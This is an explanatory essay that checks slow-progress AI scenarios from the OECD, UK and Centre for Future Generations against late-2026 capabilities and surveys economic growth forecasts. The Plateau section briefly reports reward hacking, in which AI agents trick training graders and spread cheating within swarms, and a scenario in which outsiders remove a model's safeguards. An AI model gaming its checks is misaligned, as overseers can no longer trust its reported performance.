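*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes four paths for AI. The UK government's science advisers, the Government Office for Science, have produced two sets of five scenarios. They developed the first, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), in 2023 but published it only in April 2025, and in June 2026 they replaced it with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has five scenarios with two endings each.

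| Slow scenario | What stays fixed | Latest information | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, "Progress Stalls" | The level of capability, near that of 2025 | October 2025 | None given |
| OECD, "Progress Slows" | The rate at which growth slows down | October 2025 | None given |
| UK, "AI Disappoints" | The main weaknesses of 2023's systems, and UK policy | Late 2023 | "Never predictions" |
| UK, "Slow Burn" | Slow growth after 2028, and UK policy | About May 2026 | Out of scope |
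| Centre for Future Generations, "Plateau" | Limits on training data and on what AI can do unaided | April 2025 | "Not predictive" |

The UK Government Office for Science leaves new UK policies out of its scenarios so that officials can test their own ideas against each one. The omission is not a forecast, since the office calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

The number of slow scenarios in a set doesn't measure how likely a slowdown is. The Centre for Future Generations began with nine yes/no questions, which have 512 possible combinations of answers, and dropped combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It left out the combination in which anyone can download a powerful model and nobody misuses one on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. For the 2023 UK set, the advisers cut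 32 combinations to 13, and experts then voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting.

### The OECD's four paths

Hobbs and colleagues describe each path partly by METR's measure of software task length, starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. The last column below shows the task lengths their assumptions imply for November 2026. These are ranges because they depend on the exact starting date and on when the doubling time begins to change.

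| Path | Assumption | Task length, mid-2030 | Implied for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours | 4–5 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 6–8 hours |
| Progress Continues | A doubling every seven months | 24 days | 8–10 hours |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | Over a month | 9–14 hours |

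By November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take people about 40 hours, far above every figure in the last column. The Progress Stalls scenario was out of date before the OECD published the paper in February, because the best model had reached about five hours in January. The table uses 24-hour days, so "2 days" means 48 hours of human work. AI has therefore nearly reached the mid-2030 level of Progress Slows, more than three years early.

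The comparison is rough because METR has since changed its test tasks, and software is only one of seven kinds of task in the paper. For self-driving cars, the estimated doubling time is 20 months, and the four paths for 2030 range only from three hours to one day.

The result is more mixed when AI is compared with the scenarios' written descriptions. In Progress Stalls, systems in 2030 can do some university-level mathematics, but they lose coherence on long tasks and need detailed instructions and checking. In Progress Slows, they reason like researchers in mathematics and science and can handle well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. By late 2026, AI had gone well beyond the Progress Stalls description in mathematics and software, and it matched much of the Progress Slows description.

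Robots still fit the slower scenarios. In Progress Slows, one of these, they work mostly in controlled places such as warehouses, though on increasingly complex tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, which is roughly what one would expect in that scenario.

Models' reliability is also uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested models on questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the questions.

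The OECD paper also rates nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. Its scores for the Progress Stalls scenario repeat an assessment of AI in late 2024. By these scores, the stall begins about a year before the paper's cut-off date.

Hobbs and colleagues consider a stall plausible because larger models may bring smaller gains, training in mathematics and coding may not carry over to other work, and researchers may run out of new ideas. But a lasting freeze requires all these sources of progress to fail at about the same time, whereas a slowdown requires only some of them to weaken. The paper also argues that some further improvement by 2030 is likely, because better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

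The nine specialists Hobbs and colleagues interviewed generally expected 2030 to look like Progress Slows or Progress Continues, although some thought a stall plausible. This is the closest the paper comes to ranking the scenarios by likelihood.

Technologies sometimes stop improving on the measure people had been tracking. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of passenger aircraft speed, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound. A forecast of no change would have failed in 1940 but been very accurate for decades if made in 1960. They found no decisive evidence that AI is approaching a comparable barrier.

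### From "AI Disappoints" to "Slow Burn"

The two UK sets show how far the same advisers moved their slowest scenario in under three years.

| In 2030 | AI Disappoints (2023 set) | Slow Burn (2026 set) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Struggles with multi-step tasks | Outperforms experts in software, cybersecurity and optimisation |
| AI working on its own | Semi-autonomous, in limited use | As good as a competent human assistant at well-defined tasks |
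| Supervision | Usually close | Intermittent |
| Market setback | "AI bust" in 2025 | Correction in 2028 |
| Jobs | Most unaffected | Losses mainly in junior and routine roles |

In the 2023 set, the low end of the capability scale was a system limited to "call and response", meaning it answers prompts under human oversight. In the 2026 set, even the lowest score means systems substantially more capable than today's. A score of 1 therefore can't be compared across the two sets.

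The AI Disappoints scenario soon looked outdated. In it, investors pull out of AI in 2025, but according to the Government Office for Science, external funding for AI companies rose by over 200% that year. AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the scenario's five more years of trouble with multi-step reasoning.

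The scenario was more accurate about adoption, which it predicted would stay relatively low and concentrated in larger or more technically skilled businesses. In early 2026, only about one in four UK firms used AI, and fewer than a third of employees at those firms used it.

Its authors had warned that parts of the set might soon be out of date. They were also fairly sure that AI would keep improving over the next few years, so they may never have thought AI Disappoints very likely.

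The 32 members of the public who discussed the 2023 scenarios preferred this one because it avoided the main risks in the others. They disagreed about whether it was plausible. Some pointed to earlier waves of hype that had come to nothing, and others expected society to keep pushing AI forward.

### When no option describes a stall

Raising the slowest scenario in a forecasting question keeps it above present capabilities, but excludes the possibility that progress stalls. Critics made this complaint about a question that the Forecasting Research Institute put to its panel of AI experts. It asked which of three scenarios, for slow, moderate and rapid progress, would best describe AI in 2030. Even the slow scenario assumed considerable progress, including AI that could automate basic research tasks, so anyone who expected a plateau had no accurate answer to choose.

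In the survey's defence, the question asked for the closest match, and a plateau is closest to "slow". This makes the answers usable, but the share for "slow" combines people who expect modest progress with people who expect none. A list that starts with substantial progress may also nudge respondents towards higher expectations. Adding a fourth option, "about the same as today", would have been a small change that met both objections.

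The OECD's Progress Stalls scenario describes a freeze in AI capabilities, but at a level AI has already passed. The UK advisers made the opposite choice, so their Slow Burn scenario can't be used to plan for a freeze at the level of June 2026.

### Novel insights and the mathematics of 2026

In Slow Burn, AI in 2030 supports many scientific advances but remains "limited at producing novel insights". Within six months of publication, results in mathematics had shown that claim to be too broad.

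In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply n-digit whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, as Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Researchers had widely believed that n log n was the best possible. In November OpenAI found the exact limit for the Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies, in the standard model of such calculations. Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026) notes that a computer has checked the proof. The same month, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859.

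A defender of Slow Burn could answer that mathematics is unusual because proofs can be checked, which makes it easier to train AI on. The scenario already allows AI to outperform experts where results are easy to verify, but its examples are software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation. The Government Office for Science's summary of its three capability levels includes mathematics among such areas only at the middle level, where progress continues at its present pace. In mathematics, the AI of late 2026 already resembles that middle case for 2030.

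The evidence is less clear outside mathematics. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model chose experiments so well that it needed less than half the computing power of the best expert attempt on each task. But METR found none of the models' test designs useful. The claim could still hold in 2030 if limited to fields where answers are hard to check.

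The timing in Slow Burn is also awkward. Progress slows only after 2028, yet in 2030, even in its strongest fields, AI can complete only tasks that take an experienced person "days". A 40-hour task already fits that description, since it takes five working days. Unless progress slows well before 2028, AI will probably pass the scenario's 2030 level before the scenario's slowdown begins.

One reason may be that the advisers updated some figures and not others. In the introduction, they say the length of software tasks AI can complete rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is a doubling about every three months. In the evidence section, they still give a doubling time of about seven months. They do say they drew on many sources and didn't simply extend one benchmark.

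### The Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau"

Plateau is easier to check than the other slow scenarios because its storyline includes dates. In it, AI companies run short of high-quality text to train on, and systems that act on a user's behalf keep losing track of what they are doing on long tasks. By late 2025 companies find it harder to fund huge data centres, and by late 2026 progress "has further plateaued".

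Neither funding nor progress stopped on that schedule. Besides the jump in funding for AI companies, Hobbs and colleagues cite a projection that the five highest-spending US companies would invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026. AI was also improving faster in late 2026 than in April 2025, when the Centre for Future Generations finished its work.

Some of the scenario's premises came true anyway, including the routine use of coding agents by software teams. In the scenario, AI systems also learn to trick the automatic checkers that grade them during training, a problem known as reward hacking, and this holds back their general abilities. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 94% of agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Reward hacking is a real problem, but it slowed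 progress less than the scenario predicted.

Another of Plateau's premises, that AI research isn't automated, may still hold. The think tank counts research as automated only when AI speeds up the whole process at least threefold. In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which is a slightly different measure but doesn't clearly cross that threshold.

The Plateau scenario has two endings, which depend on the result of one risky training run. In 2027, a fictional leading company trains a model with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In one ending, the gains are modest, investors leave, and AI becomes a set of cheap, useful tools by 2029. In the other, the run succeeds and progress resumes after a plateau of only about a year. A rival then releases a similar model for anyone to download, and by December 2027 outsiders have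 removed its safeguards, which leads to a wave of automated hacking.

The Centre for Future Generations also argues that "there is no business-as-usual scenario", because wider use of existing AI would change work and culture even if the technology stopped improving.

### The case for keeping a slow scenario

All these scenario sets are meant to help officials find plans that work in very different futures, rather than to be scored as forecasts. Even an unlikely scenario can be useful for that. A government counting on AI to raise productivity should know what it would do if the gains don't arrive. The Government Office for Science drew this lesson from the AI Disappoints scenario, suggesting that ministers might then need to work on barriers to adoption, such as a lack of skills.

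A stall could also begin later, from a higher level of capability. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau. Nothing that happened in 2026 rules this out, and a long run of growth doesn't show that growth will continue. Slow Burn also warns that a slowdown might leave institutions unprepared for a later sudden breakthrough.

These are good reasons to keep a slow scenario, but not an outdated one. An official who tests a cybersecurity plan against Progress Stalls would be preparing for weaker attackers than today's, so the plan might pass the test and still fail immediately in practice.

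Some users have dropped the slow cases. When the UK health department adapted the 2026 set, it took high AI capability as its baseline and used only the three more advanced scenarios. This avoids planning for systems weaker than today's, but the department loses one way to test which health plans depend on AI continuing to improve.

### What would count as evidence of a stall

One disappointing product launch is weak evidence that AI capabilities are stalling. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, users in a large public comparison didn't prefer it to some of the company's older models. But Hobbs and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 99.6% on a difficult school mathematics competition, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. Most people don't ask a chatbot competition-level questions, so they could easily have missed the improvement.

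Trends in computing power are better evidence of whether AI progress will slow. Since 2010, the computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that this growth could continue until about 2030, when electricity supply would begin to limit it. A single training run might then need 6 gigawatts, nearly a third of what all US data centres use now. A slowdown would become more likely if training runs stopped growing, but results that stopped improving while training runs kept growing would be stronger evidence of a fundamental limit.

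The same paper includes a more immediate test. Developers had been increasing the computing power used for reasoning training about tenfold a year, and one estimate was that growth would slow to about fourfold a year when it reached the limit of available computing power in 2026. If growth has slowed, the effect on capabilities wasn't visible by November.

Developers could also run short of data. The Government Office for Science says they may use up the public stock of human-written text before 2030. But an announcement that the text had run out wouldn't be enough to show a stall, because developers can also train on video, audio and AI-generated material. Stronger evidence would be that models trained on these substitutes had stopped improving.

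The clearest warning signs at present come from investment. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). Both Slow Burn and Plateau include a fall in the market, but share prices can fall and recover without affecting research, and companies tend to finish data centres they have already paid for. Cancelled construction would be a stronger sign than a bad month for shares, though its effect on new models could take a year or more to appear.

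Companies might also slow down deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A lasting deliberate slowdown would probably require most of the leading companies to take part.

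The most direct evidence of a stall would be a long period without better test results. A few months without improvement or a delayed release wouldn't be enough, because the measurements are too uncertain. In early 2026, METR's range for the length of tasks one model could complete extended to more than five times the central estimate. If task lengths double every four months, progress would have to stop for about ten months before the shortfall exceeded an error of that size.

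### How often to move the starting point

A stall scenario goes out of date when actual capabilities exceed the level it describes, and how soon that happens depends on how much growth the scenario allows for. Progress Stalls allows for one doubling, which would take seven months at the older pace and about four at the recent one. The OECD published four months after its information cut-off, so at the recent pace the scenario would be going out of date at about the time it was published.

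The first UK scenario set remained the current edition for about two and a half years. To stay ahead of actual capabilities for that long, the slowest scenario would have to allow for a 20-fold increase in task length at the older pace of growth, or a 180-fold increase at the recent pace, and it would then no longer describe a stall in any useful sense.

It would be simpler to define the stall by a rule instead of a description: the best systems stay as they are on the day somebody uses the scenario. Scenario writers could keep the storyline about investors, employers and voters for years and attach a short list of current capabilities, which they would replace as new test results come in. The list would need updating every four to seven months for software and, if the OECD's estimate still holds, every year and a half for self-driving cars.

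## Forecasts that growth, jobs and institutions will carry on

Someone can expect AI to improve quickly and still forecast that the economy, the job market and government will change slowly. This forecast is harder to refute than one that AI progress will stall, because another jump in test scores isn't evidence against it. Its main support is the long record of powerful technologies arriving while the rate of economic growth hardly changed.

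### The 2% trend

US output per person has grown at a stable rate of roughly 2% a year for 150 years, according to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). The rate held while Americans adopted electricity, cars, computers and the internet. Jones notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive.

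A forecast that output per person will keep growing at 2% a year assumes trend persistence rather than level persistence. At that rate, output per person doubles every 35 years and rises almost twentyfold in 150. A retrospective test on the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates shows how much this distinction matters. It forecasts US output per person 20 years ahead, starting from every tenth year from 1890 to 1990, and measures the error as a share of the actual outcome.

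| Forecast | Mean absolute error after 20 years |
|---|---|
| No change in output per person | 31% |
| Same growth as in the previous 20 years | 10% |
| Same growth as the average since 1870 | 10% |

Extending the trend removed about two thirds of the error, but it was far from exact. The largest miss was in the forecast made from 1940, where extending the growth of the previous 20 years, which included the Depression, gave a figure for output per person in 1960 that was 22% too low.

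The trend has also weakened this century. Output per person grew about 1.3% a year from 2000 to 2024, according to official figures. A forecast that extended the 2% trend from 2000 would have been about 17% too high by 2024, and one that assumed output per person would stay at its 2000 level would have been 27% too low.

Jones, in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, finds that past US growth came partly from temporary sources, namely rising education and a rising rate of investment in ideas. People can't keep adding years of schooling forever. If these sources fade, growth might fall below 2% unless a new technology replaces them. AI could be that technology, in which case it would be important to the economy even though the growth rate barely changed.

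Forecasts of a sudden acceleration in economic growth have done badly so far. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* checks the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that technology would make the economy grow faster, and finds no obvious increase in growth. Growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

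### Acemoglu's calculation

*The simple macroeconomics of AI*, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, gives the best-known estimate of a small effect. It uses Hulten's theorem, under which a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the saving times that part's share of the economy. If cleaning makes up 2% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.2%.

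| Step | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI could affect | 20% | Ratings of job tasks from the time of GPT-4 |
| Part of that work worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Share of the economy affected | 4.6% | 20% × 23% |
| Saving in labor costs on that work | 27% | Average of two early experiments with AI assistants |
| Saving in total costs | 14.4% | Labor is a little over half of costs |
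| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 4.6% × 14.4% |

The result is a gain of about 0.07 percentage points a year in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports that Acemoglu's estimate for GDP is somewhat larger, an increase of 1.1 to 1.6% over ten years.

The multiplication is reasonable for small changes, but the inputs all describe AI in or before the first years of chatbots. Keeping them fixed for a decade makes the economic forecast rely on a no-change forecast of AI capabilities. If half of the affected work became worth automating instead of 23%, and the cost saving doubled, the gain would be 2.9%. If AI could also affect half of all work instead of a fifth, the gain would be 7.2%.

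Acemoglu thinks the original estimate may be too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. The calculation includes only savings on existing tasks, not discoveries that AI might help scientists make.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) used Acemoglu's framework but accounted for improving models, and estimated a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years, about 30 times Acemoglu's figure. Merali gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks from their own professions and randomly assigned them either no AI or one of 13 language models. With each additional year of model progress, people finished about 8% faster. If that continued for ten years, a task would take less than half as long as it does with today's models.

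The two estimates differ largely because Acemoglu assumes AI's abilities stay at their early level, while Merali assumes they keep improving on trend. Merali's trend is not very secure, because it comes from about three years of models, only just reaches statistical significance, and is based on tasks that took 26 minutes on average. On tasks that required several steps with outside tools, the gain from AI was small enough to be due to chance, although participants had only a basic chatbot.

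Other researchers' estimates fall in between. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times his estimate.

### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to forecast the US economy, first taking everything into account and then assuming rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 69 economists took part between October 2025 and February 2026.

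| Median forecast | Everything considered | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| GDP growth a year, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work, 2030 | 61% | 59% |
| Adults working or looking for work, 2050 | 58% | 55% |

GDP grew by 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, so the main forecast is close to assuming that the trend continues. It is still higher than eight of the nine official and private projections that Karger and colleagues compared it with, which were between 1.9% and 2.1%. Only the White House budget office's projection was higher, at 2.8%.

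The economists expected modest growth even though, on average, they gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, including 14% for rapid progress. The reason they cited most often was that adoption takes time, as it did with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, falling immigration and shortages of energy and chips.

In the survey's slow scenario, which the economists gave a 39% chance, AI in 2030 can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. By November 2026, AI could already complete tasks that take people about a work week, at a 50% success rate, according to METR's measure. The survey set a stricter standard, since AI had to match people on cost and reliability, but the slow scenario still looks too slow for software.

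Correcting that would change their growth forecast only a little, because they expected even rapid progress to add less than one percentage point to growth before 2030. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. The economists were also unsure, with a typical range of 1% to 7% for annual growth in 2045–49 under rapid progress.

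### Why organizations might set the pace

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a general reason to expect slow change. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and they reject the picture of AI as a separate species that acts on its own. They argue that a new method has to become a useful product, people have to adopt it, and organizations have to reorganize around it. Factory owners who bought electric motors got the full benefit only after redesigning their buildings and routines, which took decades.

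In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now state plainly that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace of social change more than AI progress will. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up the search for new drugs, but clinical trials take years.

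This forecast is about the speed of change, and the paper doesn't argue for keeping things as they are. It criticizes people who treat today's professions and rules as "fixed points" and calls on researchers to ask whether drug testing could be faster. Success in speeding up testing would weaken the forecast.

Merali's experiment offers some support for a human limit. Larger models produced better work on their own, but when people used the models, the quality of the finished work didn't improve from one generation to the next. The participants seem to have stopped once the result was good enough. The finding also suggests that a company could get around the limit by letting AI finish the job without a person.

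The comparison with electricity has a weakness here, because an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, whereas AI agents can already rewrite much of the software a company would need to change. But they can't shorten a clinical trial or persuade a regulator, so adoption may speed up a lot in some industries and hardly at all in others.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suspects that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may explain its readership, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is wrong.

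### The case for much faster growth

The longer record makes 150 years of steady growth weaker evidence that growth will stay steady. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that growth in world output accelerated greatly over the past 10,000 years. By Maddison's estimates, world output per person grew by only about 0.05% a year between 1500 and 1820. A forecaster in 1820 who extended that trend would have expected output per person to rise by about 5% by 1913, but it more than doubled.

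Industrialization was therefore a regime shift in the growth rate, and the previous three centuries of steady data showed no sign of it. The shift was also gradual, with growth averaging only about 0.5% a year over the first 50 years, so a forecaster who kept updating the trend would have had decades to adjust.

The theory behind a second acceleration relies on a feedback loop between output and population. If an economy doubles its workers and machines, it can roughly double its output with existing technology. More people also have more ideas, so technology improves and output more than doubles. For most of history, the extra output supported a larger population, which continued the loop. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI could do most human work, companies could use their output to build more AI workers, and the loop would start again.

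Davidson uses "explosive growth" to mean that the world economy grows by more than 30% a year. It has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, Davidson notes, and doubles every 20 to 30 years. At 30% a year, it would double every two to three years.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines nine objections to this argument, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of controlling AI. It concludes that none of them rules out explosive growth, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. Land, energy and capital are hard to accumulate quickly, however many AI workers a company has. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100 if somebody develops AI that can broadly replace human labor.

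Much of the dispute is about the tasks that AI can't do. Suppose that making a product takes ten tasks of one hour each. If AI does five of them instantly and for free, each worker produces twice as much. If it does nine, each produces ten times as much. Output per worker stays limited until AI can also do the tenth. Economists call these limiting tasks weak links. Because of them, even a very large improvement in most tasks can have a modest effect on output for a long time.

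Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build this idea into a growth model. They estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Better machines for already automated tasks would have added little. In their simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if automation continues as in the past. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth keeps accelerating until incomes in the model become infinite around 2060.

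Infinite income is impossible, so the second result means only that growth becomes too fast for the model to describe. The numbers are preliminary, and the authors measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call "heroic". Still, the exercise shows that the same theory can produce about 50 more years of near-normal growth or explosive growth within 35, depending on how quickly AI reaches the last tasks.

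Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes this part of the model. Past automation left a long tail of tasks that were slow to automate, because each machine did one kind of work. A sufficiently general AI might automate those tasks quickly. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) likewise traces most of the disagreement between the two camps to weak links.

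Current evidence doesn't settle how general AI will be. METR estimates that AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which supports the claim that AI can accelerate research, at least in software. But Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results. Robots also still work mostly in controlled places. Today's AI therefore doesn't meet the condition that Erdil and Besiroglu set, so the absence of explosive growth so far is little evidence for or against their argument. But a forecaster who treats the rejected papers as evidence of a lasting limit is repeating the mistake of holding early inputs fixed.

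### The figures for 2026

The latest indicators mostly fit a forecast of slow change, though some of them would look the same either way.

| Indicator | Latest figure | Bearing on the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| US productivity, year to the third quarter | +2.1% | Matches the long-run trend |
| US productivity, third quarter alone (annual rate) | +3.6% | Favors faster growth, if it lasts |
| US unemployment, November | 4.0% | Counts against mass job loss so far |
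| US jobs, November | −6,000 | Unclear, because the workforce is shrinking |
| UK firms using AI, early 2026 | About one in four | Favors slow adoption |
| Investment by five US companies, 2025–26 | $736 billion (projected) | Shows expectations, not results |

US productivity, or output per hour of work, rose 2.1% over a full year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average since 1947, which MIT puts at about 2%. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure for a single quarter, which taken alone might look like the start of an AI boom, but quarterly figures vary a lot.

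Even a real acceleration would be hard to see at first. If annual productivity growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, a rise in the average from 2% to 3% would take about nine years of data to reach twice its standard error. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points a year would be too small to detect in practice. Merali's estimate of 20% over a decade is about 1.8 points a year, which would take around three years to detect. One normal year is therefore weak evidence against Merali's estimate and no evidence for Acemoglu's in particular. It does count against forecasts that growth would have risen dramatically by now.

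The job figures are also less clear than they look. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). That could be a sign of automation, but unemployment fell in the same month, and the labor force had shrunk by a million in a year (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Job growth averaged 47,000 a month over the latest three months, and the economist Dean Baker explains that this is enough to keep unemployment from rising with almost no net immigration (Xinhua, *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026).

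In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The rate was a little over 4% at the time, and a forecast of no change has been almost exactly right so far, though more than three of the five years remain.

The share of adults working or looking for work has moved more, falling from 62.6% in January 2025 to 61.8% in November 2026. At that pace it would be about 60.4% at the start of 2030, between the economists' main forecast and their forecast under rapid AI progress. Retirement and low immigration could easily account for the decline, so attributing it to AI would be premature.

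If AI is eliminating jobs, the effect may appear first among particular workers. Karger and colleagues cite a US study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall, but it was no larger at companies that had adopted AI, which suggests that something else may have caused it.

Investment is the easiest figure to misread because building data centers adds to output and employment before AI makes anyone more productive. Rainey credits AI spending with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November. Such gains would appear even if the data centers later proved a poor investment.

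### A policy that changed in a day

Forecasters who assume that institutions change slowly also hold government policy fixed. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine top AI models up to 30 days before release, and that expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then let the company restore them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the outcome as a licensing system in practice.

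As of May, companies had always released models without the government's permission, but a forecast that they would continue to do so was wrong within weeks. Reading the law would not have helped a forecaster much. Congress passed nothing new, and officials used their existing powers in a new way, so how slowly statutes change is a poor guide to how fast an agency can act.

A few officials can reverse a policy in a day, whereas the growth rate averages the decisions of millions of companies and workers, most of whom can't change course together.
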